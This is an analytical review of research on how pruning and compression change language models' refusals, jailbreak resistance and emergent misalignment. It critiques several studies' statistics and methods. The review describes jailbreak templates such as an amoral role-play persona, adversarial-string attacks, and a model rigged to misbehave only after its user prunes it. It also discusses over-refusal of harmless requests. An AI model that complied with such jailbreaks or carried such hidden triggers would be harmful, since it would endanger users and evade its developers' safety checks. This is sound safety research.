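Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad behaviour, such as giving risky financial advice, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. An earlier version of Orgad and colleagues' study, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, attributed this to compression, arguing that if one small set of weights serves many kinds of harm, training that engages those weights in one area could cause bad behaviour in the others.

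The revised study drops that explanation. Pruning the harmful-generation weights before the narrow training reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally. Pruning a different small set worked much better. To find this set, the researchers fine-tuned a model on bad advice and scored its weights by their contribution to its replies. They then pruned the set from the original model and fine-tuned that model. It learned the narrow behaviour as well as it had without pruning, but generalised it less. A set found using bad advice on one subject, such as medicine, often also reduced the misalignment caused by training on another. Complying with harmful requests and becoming broadly misaligned therefore seem to depend on largely different weights, although pruning a small set can weaken either.

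## The case that moderate pruning makes aligned models harder to jailbreak

Orgad and colleagues chose which weights to remove in order to weaken harmful generation, but Hasan and colleagues improved safety without targeting safety-related weights. They applied an ordinary compression method to three chat models, with no retraining, and Llama 2 then refused more jailbreak prompts. This is surprising if safety training is brittle, because removing weights ought to weaken it. The evidence that moderate pruning helps is thin, though, and later researchers got larger effects by choosing what to remove with safety in mind.

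### Light pruning and ten jailbreak templates

Hasan and colleagues tested Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2, which each have about 7 billion weights. Meta had trained Llama 2 Chat for safety with RLHF, but the other two models had no RLHF. The researchers used Wanda to remove the lowest-scoring 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in each model's attention and feed-forward layers.

The researchers wrote 225 harmful tasks, 45 for each of five subjects: misinformation, cybercrime, other unlawful acts, hate speech, and drugs and dangerous practices. They put each task into ten jailbreak templates, which are reusable prompts that wrap a request in a misleading story or set of instructions. Four templates use role-play, three shift the model's attention to another activity, and three rely on claims of special privileges. One example combines a template in which the model plays an amoral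 forum user called Kevin with a request for combinations of drugs. The unpruned Llama 2 played Kevin and made suggestions. The versions with 10% and 20% pruning also began in character but then refused.

Hasan and colleagues found that pruning raised Llama 2's refusals by 8.5% on average. The effect was largest at 20% sparsity, but at 30% the model was easier to jailbreak than before pruning. Vicuna improved less, and Mistral showed no consistent gain. They conclude that light pruning strengthens whatever safety training a model already has.

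The gain also depended heavily on the template. An early version of the paper breaks the results down by template and subject, and averaging over the five subjects gives these refusal rates for Llama 2:

| Prompt | Unpruned | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task without a template | 85.8% | 85.3% | 89.3% | 86.7% |
| Template "AIM" | 61.8% | 73.8% | 83.6% | 62.2% |
| Template "CHARACTER" | 58.2% | 61.8% | 63.6% | 54.2% |

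Pruning at 20% added about 22 percentage points against one template and 5 against the other. This difference limits how far the average can be trusted, because the test's 2,250 prompts use only ten templates, a small sample of the jailbreaks that might be used against a model.

Incoherent output can't explain the extra refusals, because irrelevant and wrong answers count as successful jailbreaks. A model that pruning had reduced to gibberish would therefore look less safe. The classifier that sorted the replies made no errors on 59 validation examples, and the researchers also checked its labels by hand.

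### What pruning did to general ability

Llama 2 lost little general ability at 20% sparsity and somewhat more at 30%. These scores are from the early version:

| Test | Unpruned | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five benchmarks | 59.4 | 59.3 | 58.9 | 57.8 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 48.3 | 48.2 | 47.3 | 45.6 |
| AltQA (finding answers in long documents) | 63.4 | 63.8 | 63.6 | 60.1 |
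| Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) | 6.94 | 7.02 | 7.17 | 7.33 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 7 means the model is about as uncertain as it would be with seven equally likely next tokens.

The two versions of the paper report opposite effects of pruning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the early version, the unpruned model scored 7.35% and the pruned models scored 17% to 18%. In the later version, pruning to 30% sparsity lowered the score from 19.71% to 15.47%, a loss of about a fifth of the correct answers. The unpruned score changed far more between versions than the pruned scores did, so the early gain probably came from how the test was run.

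AltQA is relevant to safety because jailbreak templates are long, and a model that handles long prompts poorly might refuse or fail to comply only because it missed the task. AltQA scores stay stable up to 20% pruning, which makes this explanation unlikely. However, none of these tests measures whether the pruned model refuses more harmless requests. Putting harmless tasks into the same ten templates would show whether pruning made Llama 2 better at detecting harm or just more likely to refuse unusual prompts.

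### Pruning as regularization

Hasan and colleagues explain the gain as regularization, a general name for methods that stop a model from fitting accidental details of its training data. Linear regression shows how removing weights can do this. Suppose the true effect of an input is β and the fitted weight is b. If the inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the weight's error adds (b − β)² to the expected squared error on new data. Setting the weight to zero changes that contribution to β². Pruning therefore helps when

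|β| < |b − β|

or in words, when the true effect is smaller than the mistake in estimating it. With a true effect of 0.1 and a fitted weight of 0.3, pruning lowers the error from 0.04 to 0.01. With a true effect of 0.8 and a fitted weight of 1.0, it raises the error from 0.04 to 0.64. Small weights are more likely to be of the first kind. Light pruning can therefore improve a model, and heavier pruning starts to remove weights it needs, which would give the same rise and fall as Llama 2's refusals.

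The paper's linear-regression experiment makes this explanation plausible, but a language model is very different from a linear regression, and the analogy doesn't show which behaviours count as accidental detail. Safety training is a late and fairly small change to a model, so one could just as well expect regularization to erase it.

The other two pieces of evidence come from the language models themselves, and the first concerns attention. For each token, Hasan and colleagues ranked the other tokens by how strongly it attended to them, then added up the ranks of the words in the harmful task. These words ranked higher in the pruned models, at every level of severity and for all five subjects, so the models attended more to the task and less to the story around it. In the Kevin example, the shift was strongest in the later layers. Hasan and colleagues also found that pruning all the matrices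 at 20% protected Llama 2 better than pruning only the feed-forward ones, which suggests that pruning the attention matrices contributes to the protection.

This fits the result from Arditi and colleagues, in which an adversarial string drew certain attention heads away from the user's instruction and the refusal signal almost vanished. Keeping attention on the instruction should then preserve the signal. But the shift in attention kept growing as sparsity increased, while refusals peaked at 20% and fell at 30%, so sharper attention can't be the whole explanation. Either pruning had damaged something else at 30%, or the measured shift in attention never drove the refusals. The size of the shift also varied a lot with the template, particularly depending on whether the task came at the end or in the middle.

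The remaining evidence is that pruned models have higher perplexity on jailbreak templates, which may mean they are more sensitive to the artificial wording. But pruning also raises perplexity on ordinary text, from 6.94 to 7.17 on WikiText at 20% pruning. The rise on templates supports this explanation only to the extent that it exceeds the rise on ordinary text.

### How well the result holds up

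The later version adds a test against GCG, the automated search for adversarial strings that Wei and colleagues also drew on. Of only ten prompts, the attack succeeded on four with the unpruned model and none with the pruned one. The paper reports a p-value of 0.03, meaning a 3% chance of a gap that large if pruning made no difference.

Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, is less favourable. If pruning had no effect, the four successes could have fallen anywhere among the 20 attempts, and the chance that all four would fall in the unpruned half is

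C(10, 4) / C(20, 4) = 210 / 4,845 ≈ 0.043

That is the one-sided value, which doesn't account for the possibility that pruning makes a model less safe. The two-sided value is 0.087. If both models received the same ten prompts, a paired test is more appropriate, and it gives 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. The study also made four comparisons, which makes a striking result more likely to occur by chance. A standard correction multiplies the p-value by four, raising Fisher's two-sided value to about 0.35. Four successes against none is suggestive, but it wouldn't persuade anyone who already doubted the effect.

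A larger test used AdvBench's 520 requests, both plain and inside the ten templates, for a total of 5,720 prompts. Llama 2 failed to refuse 21 of them before pruning and 14 after, a difference that could easily be chance. The unpruned model already refused 99.6% of the prompts, so the test had almost no room to show an improvement.

With the same templates, Llama 2 refused nearly all the AdvBench tasks but far fewer of those that Hasan and colleagues wrote. Even without a template, it refused only 56% of their misinformation tasks. The gain therefore appears on tasks that are borderline for the model, where a small shift towards caution would change many answers. Such a gain could still be useful, but it is less than general resistance to jailbreaks.

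Hasan and colleagues attribute Mistral's lack of improvement to its weak safety training. Another possible explanation is that pruning hardly changed Mistral as a language model, so its refusals hardly changed either. In the early version, pruning at 30% raised perplexity on WikiText by 5.6% in Llama 2, 3.8% in Vicuna and only 0.1% in Mistral. With only three models, the order of the gains fits both explanations equally well.

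No replication on models released in 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published, though the original paper recommended testing larger models and other compression methods. Jailbreak success against the untampered Qwen 2.5 7B baseline in *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) rose slightly, from 7.7% to 9.3%, after 20% Wanda pruning and reached 22.0% at 50%. Other studies also report that compression weakens refusals, including *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) and one by Elluru and colleagues, who saw a sharp change between 30% and 50% sparsity. The increased resistance to jailbreaks at 20% pruning may well be real for Llama 2, but there is little reason to expect it in other models.

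### Removing the weights least relevant to refusals

After removing the weights that matter most for refusals, Wei and colleagues tried removing the ones that matter least, on the theory that these might harm safety. They scored the weights on the opening words of refusals, pruned the lowest-scoring ones at several levels of sparsity, and kept only models whose mean accuracy stayed above 0.5.

The pruned versions of Llama 2 7B were slightly harder to jailbreak when the model answered five times with some randomness. Removing the least relevant ranks had a similar effect. Against adversarial strings, the results of removing ranks were inconsistent. Wei and colleagues suggest this is because they found the strings by attacking the original model, and a string tuned to one set of weights may not work on another. A lower attack success rate may therefore show only that the attack doesn't suit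 the changed weights.

They infer that the weights they removed "may undermine the model's safety", but the scores don't directly support that. Both SNIP and Wanda scores ignore sign, so a weight that strongly reduced refusals would get a high SNIP score and stay in the model. The lowest-scoring weights individually have almost no effect on refusals in either direction. If removing many of them helps, the benefit must come from their combined effect or from their effect on attack prompts, which the calibration data didn't include. Regularization could explain such a benefit.

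Which weights are pruned matters even when the amount of pruning is fixed. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) changes the scoring rule of SparseGPT, a standard pruning method, to reduce social bias in the pruned model. Its models also gave unsafe answers less often on HarmBench than models pruned with standard SparseGPT, at 42.5% versus 51.0% for Vicuna 1.5 7B and 19.0% versus 26.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. Both models in each comparison are pruned, so these results don't show that either is safer than the original.

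### Pruning "unsafe tickets"

The strongest results come from pruning weights that are more active in unsafe answers. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains small subnetworks, or "winning tickets", that could do its job alone. The paper proposes that models also contain unsafe tickets, subnetworks left over from pretraining that produce harmful answers, and that safety training hides these without removing them.

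Their method starts with the model's own behaviour. They collect its replies to a range of prompts, have the classifier Llama Guard 4 label each one safe or unsafe, and select a varied sample of both. They then compute Wanda scores on the reply tokens alone, once for the unsafe replies and once for the safe ones, and divide:

I = S_unsafe / (S_safe + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A high ratio marks a weight as more active in unsafe replies. They prune one matrix at a time, recomputing the scores as they go, and stop once they have removed at least 3% of the model's parameters. A search tries several sequences of removals and keeps those that make unsafe replies less likely while preserving the safe ones.

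The formula has a consequence that the paper doesn't discuss. The size of the weight is a factor in both Wanda scores, so it cancels, leaving roughly

I ≈ ‖X_j‖ on unsafe replies / ‖X_j‖ on safe replies

Every weight attached to input j then gets nearly the same score, so the method in effect cuts off whole inputs rather than picking single weights. In all three Mistral models, the search pruned only the attention output matrices and the second feed-forward matrices. The inputs to the second feed-forward matrices are neurons, so pruning there comes close to switching off neurons that are unusually active in harmful answers.

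The table shows results for six models. An answer counts as unsafe if Llama Guard flags it and it contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals. The second column of results is for harmless requests that look dangerous. Another language model graded utility from 1 to 10.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals of harmless requests | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% → 1.17% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
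| Mistral Nemo (12B) | 24.2% → 4.33% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral Small | 15.8% → 3.83% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 8.00% → 0.67% | 40.2% → 43.0% | 7.40 → 6.97 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.67% → 1.00% | 42.5% → 65.0% | 7.35 → 6.48 |
| Llama 3 8B, further fine-tuned | 20.2% → 3.67% | 43.0% → 24.3% | 8.61 → 7.13 |

The Mistral 7B here is Instruct v0.2, which showed no consistent gain from Hasan and colleagues' pruning. A model with weak safety training can evidently still benefit if the right weights are removed. Careful selection matters, because removing 3% of the weights uniformly in a single pass left 11.2% of answers unsafe and cut utility to 2.70. Wei and colleagues also removed up to about 3% of a model's weights, but refusals collapsed, so the amount pruned is a very poor predictor of the effect on safety.

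Jailbreaks also became less effective. On Mistral 7B, GCG's success rate fell from 53.2% to 17.5%. The success rates of three other automated attacks, which write their prompts in ordinary language, fell from 45–54% to 0.7–22%. The stated target was the unpruned Mistral, so it is unclear whether the attacks searched for new prompts that work on the pruned model. If they didn't, the caution about out-of-date strings applies here too.

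Along with these gains, Mistral 7B's refusals of harmless requests doubled to nearly half, and its utility fell by almost a point. Si and colleagues call the trade-off balanced, and it does compare well with some alternatives. A long prompt telling the model to put safety first eliminated unsafe answers but made it refuse 59.7% of the harmless requests. Circuit breaking, which fine-tunes a model to produce scrambled output in response to harmful requests, made it fail on all the harmless ones. With DPO, the model refused only 23.7% of harmless requests, but unsafe answers fell only to 17.0%. Llama 3 is the only case in the table where unsafe answers and refusals of harmless requests both fell. That model had lost some of its safety training in later fine-tuning, and it had the largest drop in utility.

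The test for unsafe answers is also lenient. Llama Guard 4 catches only 69% of unsafe content on Meta's own test set, and it agreed with a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, on 84% of judgements. The list of refusal phrases includes "Sorry", "unethical" and "illegal", so a reply that calls the request illegal and then answers it counts as safe. Pruning can produce such replies, as it did when Orgad and colleagues' Qwen model apologised and then answered.

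Pruning probably did not remove an unsafe ticket, if that means the ability to write harmful answers. Si and colleagues compared the loss on individual tokens before and after pruning. The pruned Mistral processed harmful prompts as well as before, but it assigned a much lower probability to the first token of a harmful answer and a higher probability to the words of a refusal. Its refusal rate on HarmBench rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. A stronger tendency to start with a refusal would explain all of these results, even if the model could still write harmful answers. Removing refusals and then prefilling the answer, as Orgad and colleagues did, would show whether the unsafe ticket is gone or just harder to reach.

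### Pruning what fine-tuning added

Another approach leaves the original model alone and removes parts of a later update. Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Pruning LoRA*, deal with models that have lost some of their safety during LoRA fine-tuning. They compare each layer's LoRA update Δ with the alignment update, M = W_aligned − W_base. The projection

P = M(MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ

keeps the part of an update that lies within the directions of M. If Δ and PΔ are far apart, they treat the layer's update as a safety risk and delete it. They delete the ten layers with the greatest distance, so the chat model's own weights remain as they were.

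In one experiment, fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 5.22% to 25.32%. An attack counted as successful if the response contained no refusal keywords. Deleting the ten layers lowered the rate to 6.92% and barely changed the quality of the summaries. Gemma 7B recovered less. Its rate was 9.26% before fine-tuning, 70.46% after it, and 25.64% after pruning. When the training data was entirely harmless, pruning lowered Llama 2's rate from 25.23% to 4.61%.

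The results are better than the theory behind them. This method assumes that the leading directions of an alignment update are specific to safety, but Ponkshe and colleagues found that they aren't. The printed formula also can't be quite what the researchers computed, because if M is square and invertible, P is the identity matrix, PΔ equals Δ, and every distance is zero. Deleting almost any ten layers of a harmful update might help, since it undoes part of the training. But deleting 20 layers gave a slightly higher attack success rate than deleting ten (8.62% versus 6.92%). The experiments vary the distance measure and the number of layers, but they don't test the ranking itself by comparing it with a random choice of layers.

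*Antidote* (2024) also prunes after fine-tuning, but it removes individual weights of the fine-tuned model, choosing those that score highest on harmful data. For LoRA, deletion may not be necessary. When Ao and colleagues replaced the suspect updates with their projected versions instead, Llama 2's attack success rate was 6.73%, practically the same as with deletion.

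## Does pruning for efficiency weaken refusals?

Most people who prune a model want it to be smaller or faster, and they choose what to remove without considering refusals. Light pruning of individual weights often barely changes the overall refusal rate. Removing half the weights, or whole layers, usually makes a model less safe, though a test that uses only plain requests can miss the change.

### Refusals at 50% sparsity

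Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used Wanda to remove half the weights of Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct. They calibrated Wanda once on harmful requests paired with refusals, and once on everyday instructions with safety-related content removed. They also pruned Llama 2 by weight size alone. The table gives attack success rates on 100 AdvBench requests, counting an attack as successful if the reply lacks a typical refusal phrase. The table's plain requests and sampled replies did not use the chat format.

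| Model | Pruning | Plain request | Added adversarial string | Sampled replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | none | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 | Wanda, refusal data | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Llama 2 | Wanda, everyday data | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2 | by size alone | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 | none | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 | Wanda, refusal data | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3 | Wanda, everyday data | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

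Wanda barely changed how Llama 2 handled plain requests, so a developer who tested only those would have found nothing wrong. But adversarial strings worked more than twice as often after pruning with everyday calibration data as they did before pruning. The increases for both models with refusal data were small enough to be due to chance.

Pruning by size did far more harm. It also lowered general ability the most, to an average accuracy of about 54% on five benchmarks, compared with 61% for Wanda on everyday data. Some of the 60% may therefore be damaged text that contains no refusal phrase.

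Chhabra and Khalili wanted to explain an earlier finding about quantization, the other common way to compress a model. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) had tested three models on eight aspects of trustworthiness in *Decoding Compressed Trust*. A model quantized to 4 bits was as trustworthy as the original, while pruning to 50% sparsity made models significantly less trustworthy. Scores on harmless tasks didn't reveal the full increase in risk.

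Chhabra and Khalili found that every compressed model still had a refusal direction, and that it still controlled refusals. In the quantized models, this direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the original. In the pruned versions of Llama 2, the similarity was 0.34 to 0.54, and the most effective direction usually came from a different layer or token. They conclude that this shift is why pruned models are less safe.

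Their results don't support that conclusion well. In both models, calibrating on refusals moved the direction further than calibrating on everyday instructions did, yet produced the safer model. Llama 2's similarity was 0.35 with refusal data and 0.54 with everyday data, and Llama 3's was 0.73 and 0.90. Some of the apparent rotation may come from comparing directions at different tokens. Wollschläger and colleagues found that many directions can control refusals, so a small change in the model could alter which one scores best without changing much about how the model refuses.

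Elluru and colleagues saw a similar contrast in the image-processing parts of vision-language models. In LLaVA 7B, the features shared by the original and pruned models had an average similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.73 after 4-bit quantization. Pruning seems to rotate a model's internal representations more than quantization does, but it is less clear that the rotation is what weakens refusals.

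Chhabra and Khalili's repair strengthens the original refusal direction in one layer of the pruned model. For each matrix W that writes to the residual stream in that layer, they compute

W_new = W + α r rᵀ W

where r is the original direction and α is a small number. If r has length 1, this multiplies the part of the output along r by 1 + α and leaves the rest alone. For Llama 2 pruned on everyday data, the success rate of adversarial strings fell by 41%, from 0.24 to about 0.14, and benchmark accuracy hardly changed. The repair fills in zeros, so that layer loses some of its sparsity.

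Not all the reported gains make sense. Llama 3's rate of 0.01 on plain requests is one success in 100, which can't fall by the reported 18.4%. The evaluation covers harmful requests and general benchmarks but doesn't test whether the models refuse harmless requests, an obvious risk of strengthening this direction.

### Lighter pruning

Results at 10% and 20% sparsity are the fairest test of Hasan and colleagues' claim that moderate pruning makes models safer. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* tests six chat models, pruned by weight size, on 100 plain harmful requests. It reports how many refusals each model lost and how many answers changed in either direction. Subtracting the first number from the second gives the number of requests the model began to refuse.

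| Model | Refusals lost / gained at 10% | Refusals lost / gained at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 / 11 | 14 / 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 / 3 | 2 / 4 |
| Phi-3.5 mini (3.8B) | 9 / 9 | 10 / 12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2 / 2 | 7 / 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 / 3 | 4 / 7 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 7 / 7 | 7 / 5 |

At 10% sparsity the models together lost 28 refusals and gained 35, and at 20% they lost 44 and gained 40. The overall refusal rate hardly changed, although the paper emphasises the losses and concludes that compression systematically degrades guardrails. Pruning did change which requests the models refused, and that matters to a developer who has checked particular requests on the original model.

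These counts come from a keyword search that treats any reply containing "illegal", "dangerous" or "harmful" as a refusal, so some of the added refusals may be answers with a warning. The search could also hide real losses, because a request that the model refused before pruning and answered with a warning afterward would count as refused both times. The paper also suggests that larger models are more stable, which is true within the Llama family, but the 2-billion-parameter Gemma changed less than the 7-billion-parameter Mistral.

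Elluru and colleagues used a stricter test on LLaVA-v1.6-13B. The test had 420 harmful inputs, some with the harm in the text and others in the image. Another language model judged whether each reply refused the request and whether it made sense.

| Compression | Harmful answers | Incoherent replies | Genuine refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| Wanda, 10% | 61.6% | 1.4% | 37.0% |
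| Wanda, 20% | 62.3% | 2.1% | 35.6% |
| Wanda, 30% | 64.4% | 3.8% | 31.7% |
| Wanda, 50% | 56.1% | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| 4-bit quantization | 64.2% | 1.9% | 33.9% |

Refusals fell slowly up to 30% sparsity and then sharply by 50%. Nothing between 30% and 50% sparsity was tested, so the sharp drop could begin anywhere in that range. At 50%, the model gave fewer harmful answers than before pruning, but only because more than a fifth of its replies no longer made sense. Among the coherent replies, the share of refusals fell from 39% to 28%.

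Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) had already warned about this effect in *Beyond Perplexity*. They pruned Llama 2 and Tülu 2, a fine-tuned version of it, with four methods at 10% to 60% sparsity. In Llama 2 13B, heavy pruning by weight size brought measured toxicity close to zero because the output was no longer language and the classifier found nothing toxic in it.

The evidence supports a narrow form of the optimistic claim. At 10% to 20% sparsity, removing individual weights may leave the refusal rate roughly unchanged, and in Llama 2 it may help against some jailbreaks. LLaVA's refusals declined slightly even at those levels. None of these later results shows that ordinary pruning improves safety in general, and at 50% sparsity the evidence suggests that it makes models less safe.

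A model's initial safety might explain some of the differences. Llama 3 was safer than Llama 2 both before and after pruning in Chhabra and Khalili's tests, while LLaVA refused only 39% of requests before pruning and never improved. These results are compatible with Hasan and colleagues' view that light pruning can strengthen safety training only where it already exists, but the support is weak because the models, prompts and scoring rules also differ. There is even less evidence on which parts of the network to prune, beyond Hasan and colleagues' comparison in Llama 2.

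### Removing whole layers

Structured pruning can weaken refusals more, even at a lower percentage. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) deleted 12.5% to 25% of the layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, mainly choosing layers whose output differed little from their input. The models' refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell from 66–97% to 29–51%.

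Results for Llama 3.2 1B allow a rough comparison between removing layers and unstructured pruning. The model lost a net four refusals out of 100 after 20% of its weights were set to zero. When Dhoka and colleagues removed two of its 16 layers, its refusal rate fell by at least 15 percentage points. The two tests used different prompts and different rules for recognising refusals, but the gap is large.

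However, some other abilities declined more than refusals did. In all four models, function calling (producing a correctly formatted request to another program) kept at most 5% of its original score and school mathematics at most 7%, while safety kept 29% to 64% after a correction for chance. The loss of refusals here looks like part of broad damage rather than the removal of a small safety region.

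After pruning, developers often train a model briefly to recover lost abilities, and the training data affects how often it refuses. Dhoka and colleagues retrained their pruned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on several mixtures. The original model refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. Retraining on a mixture that included safety examples restored this excessive caution. The model retrained on a mixture without safety examples refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones.

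A single safety score can hide that difference completely. Dhoka and colleagues' balanced score is the average of the refusal rate on unsafe prompts and the compliance rate on harmless ones:

- Original: (0.97 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.73
- Retrained without safety examples: (0.50 + 0.94) / 2 = 0.72

The scores are nearly identical, although the second model refuses only about half as many unsafe prompts.

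The order of pruning and fine-tuning also matters. Xu and colleagues pruned Llama 2 7B to 50% sparsity either before or after fine-tuning it to follow instructions. The models pruned first followed instructions better and generally produced less toxic text, but they showed more social bias in multiple-choice questions. Training after pruning lets the remaining weights adapt to the removal of the others. This might also help refusals if the training data contains them, but the experiment didn't measure refusals.

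Some newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, which has many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Using fewer experts makes these models faster, and *SafeStart* (2026) addresses the resulting loss of safety. It also cites evidence that permanently compressing such models weakens safety. Its proposed fix works while the model is running and aims to restore the original model's refusals, not to make the model more cautious than it was.

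### What the calibration data leaves out

Sun and colleagues calibrated their pruning on 128 samples of web text from a large collection called C4. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025) describes this kind of text as the default calibration set for pruning language models. Web pages can contain harmful material, but rarely a harmful request to a chatbot followed by a refusal. A weight that matters only in that situation can therefore look unimportant.

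An example with invented numbers shows how this happens with Wanda, which multiplies a weight's size by the length of its input over the calibration text. Here the calibration text is 100 tokens of ordinary text. Input A is 0.5 on every token, so its length is 0.5 × √100 = 5. Input B responds mainly to harmful requests and is only 0.02 on each ordinary token, so its length is 0.2.

| Weight | Size | Score on ordinary text | Contribution to the output on a harmful request |
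|---|---|---|---|
| On input A | 0.1 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| On input B | 1.0 | 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 1.0 × 3 = 3.0 |

Wanda removes the weight on input B first, even though that weight contributes 60 times as much when input B rises to 3 on a harmful request. If five of the 100 calibration tokens came from harmful requests, input B's length would be √(5 × 3² + 95 × 0.02²), or about 6.7. The weight would then score 6.7, and Wanda would keep it.

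Chhabra and Khalili's comparison fits this explanation, since calibrating on refusals left both models less vulnerable to adversarial strings. But their calibration and test requests both came from AdvBench, so the benefit might be smaller on other kinds of harm. Calibrating on refusals also slightly lowered general ability in Llama 2, where average accuracy was 59.5% with refusal data and 61.2% with everyday data. In Llama 3, the two were almost equal. A mixture of both kinds of data might avoid most of the loss.

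Calibration data can't explain all of the damage to refusals. Pruning by size uses no calibration data and would keep the large weight on input B, yet it damaged Llama 2's refusals most, so general damage to the network matters too. Ordinary calibration data protects many of the weights that refusals depend on because, as Wei and colleagues found, ordinary answers depend on many of the same ones. This may be part of why refusals often survive fairly heavy pruning.

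The choice of calibration data probably matters more for SparseGPT than for Wanda. Wanda uses the data only to decide which weights to remove, whereas SparseGPT also uses it to adjust the remaining weights to compensate. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) found that results varied more with the data source under SparseGPT, and suggests this adjustment as a plausible reason. If the data contains no refusals, the adjustments preserve the model's behaviour on ordinary text but could make it more or less likely to refuse harmful requests.

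Research on social bias shows that changing how pruning methods score weights can make a large difference. *Debias-SparseGPT* uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, and penalises changes in how the model represents that difference. One test uses questions that a fair reader would decline to answer, such as which of two people is likely to fail a driving test. After Debias-SparseGPT pruning at 25% sparsity, Llama 3.1 8B correctly chose "not stated" 60.5% of the time, compared with 35.6% after standard SparseGPT, with practically the same perplexity. Using pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests might protect refusals in the same way.

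*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) offers a different explanation for why jailbreaks work better on pruned models. It argues that pruning brings harmless and adversarial prompts closer together inside the model, which makes them harder to tell apart. If so, protecting the weights that produce refusals wouldn't be enough, because the model would also need to keep recognising the requests it should refuse.

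### Protecting refusals during pruning

Calibration happens once, before anyone uses the model, whereas dynamic pruning selects which parts to skip while the model runs, based on the current input. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) adapts Probe Pruning to protect refusals. The original method runs a small part of the input a few layers ahead and uses the result to estimate which channels matter. A channel is one input to a matrix and all the weights attached to it.

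Patel and colleagues add a record of how active each channel usually is on harmful and on harmless prompts. They turn the current activity and both records into distributions that sum to 1, and measure how far the current one, p, is from each record, q:

KL(p, q) = Σ p_c log(p_c / q_c)

The sum runs over the channels c, and a smaller value means a closer match. If the input looks more like the harmful prompts, the method first reserves the channels most active on such prompts, then fills the remaining places by ordinary importance. At 30% pruning it keeps 70% of the channels, with up to 30% of the total reserved for safety. The paper's inequality is reversed, but the text and diagram make the intention clear.

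With 30% of the model pruned, Llama 2 7B refused 57% of jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak collection under the new method, compared with 38% under Probe Pruning and 32% when the pruned channels were random. Qwen 2.5 14B and Gemma 3 12B also refused more with the new method. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The share of prompts that Llama 2 wrongly accepted fell from 31.3% to 25.4% in the table, but from 35.3% to 21.6% in the text. In either case, the model pruned with the new method was still clearly less safe than the unpruned one.

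Patel and colleagues assume that the channels most active on harmful prompts include the ones that produce refusals. That is probably true, but the same channels may also help the model understand the request or write a harmful answer. Reserving an equal number of channels that are active on harmless prompts would show whether it matters that the channels were chosen using harmful ones. Without that control, it is unclear whether some of the gain comes simply from keeping a stable set of highly active channels.

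### What to test again

Anyone who compresses a model should test the final version for safety, because a good result for the original doesn't carry over. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* recommends repeating safety tests after every change, before making the next one. Those changes include any training to repair the pruned model, since Dhoka and colleagues' Qwen model could become either overcautious or much too permissive depending on the training data.

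The most informative comparison is to run the same requests through the original and compressed models and count the refusals lost and gained. The requests need to include harmful ones and harmless ones that look dangerous, with a separate refusal rate for each. They also need to include jailbreaks, because Llama 2's answers to plain requests didn't show that adversarial strings had become more effective. If the model will use tools, function calling needs a separate test.

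Someone should also read a sample of the replies. Dhoka and colleagues found that their program missed refusals from Llama because it searched for words like "can't" with a straight apostrophe, while Llama's replies used a curly one. Reading the replies would also show whether a fall in harmful answers comes from refusals or from gibberish. Models from unknown publishers need particular care because *Fewer Weights, More Problems* shows that someone can prepare a model to misbehave only after its user prunes it.

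## Do the safety and capability scores show what was removed?

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments in which pruning changed a safety score a lot and a capability score a little. Researchers inferred that they had removed refusals, or harmful answers, and left the rest of the model alone. That inference is reliable only if the scores are, but a search for refusal phrases can count gibberish as compliance, and a multiple-choice average can make a badly damaged model look nearly intact.

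### Nonsense that counts as compliance

The search for refusal phrases that Wei and colleagues used works fairly well for an unpruned chat model, which usually either refuses or answers. But a pruned model may also repeat one letter or go off topic, and the search counts both as successful attacks.

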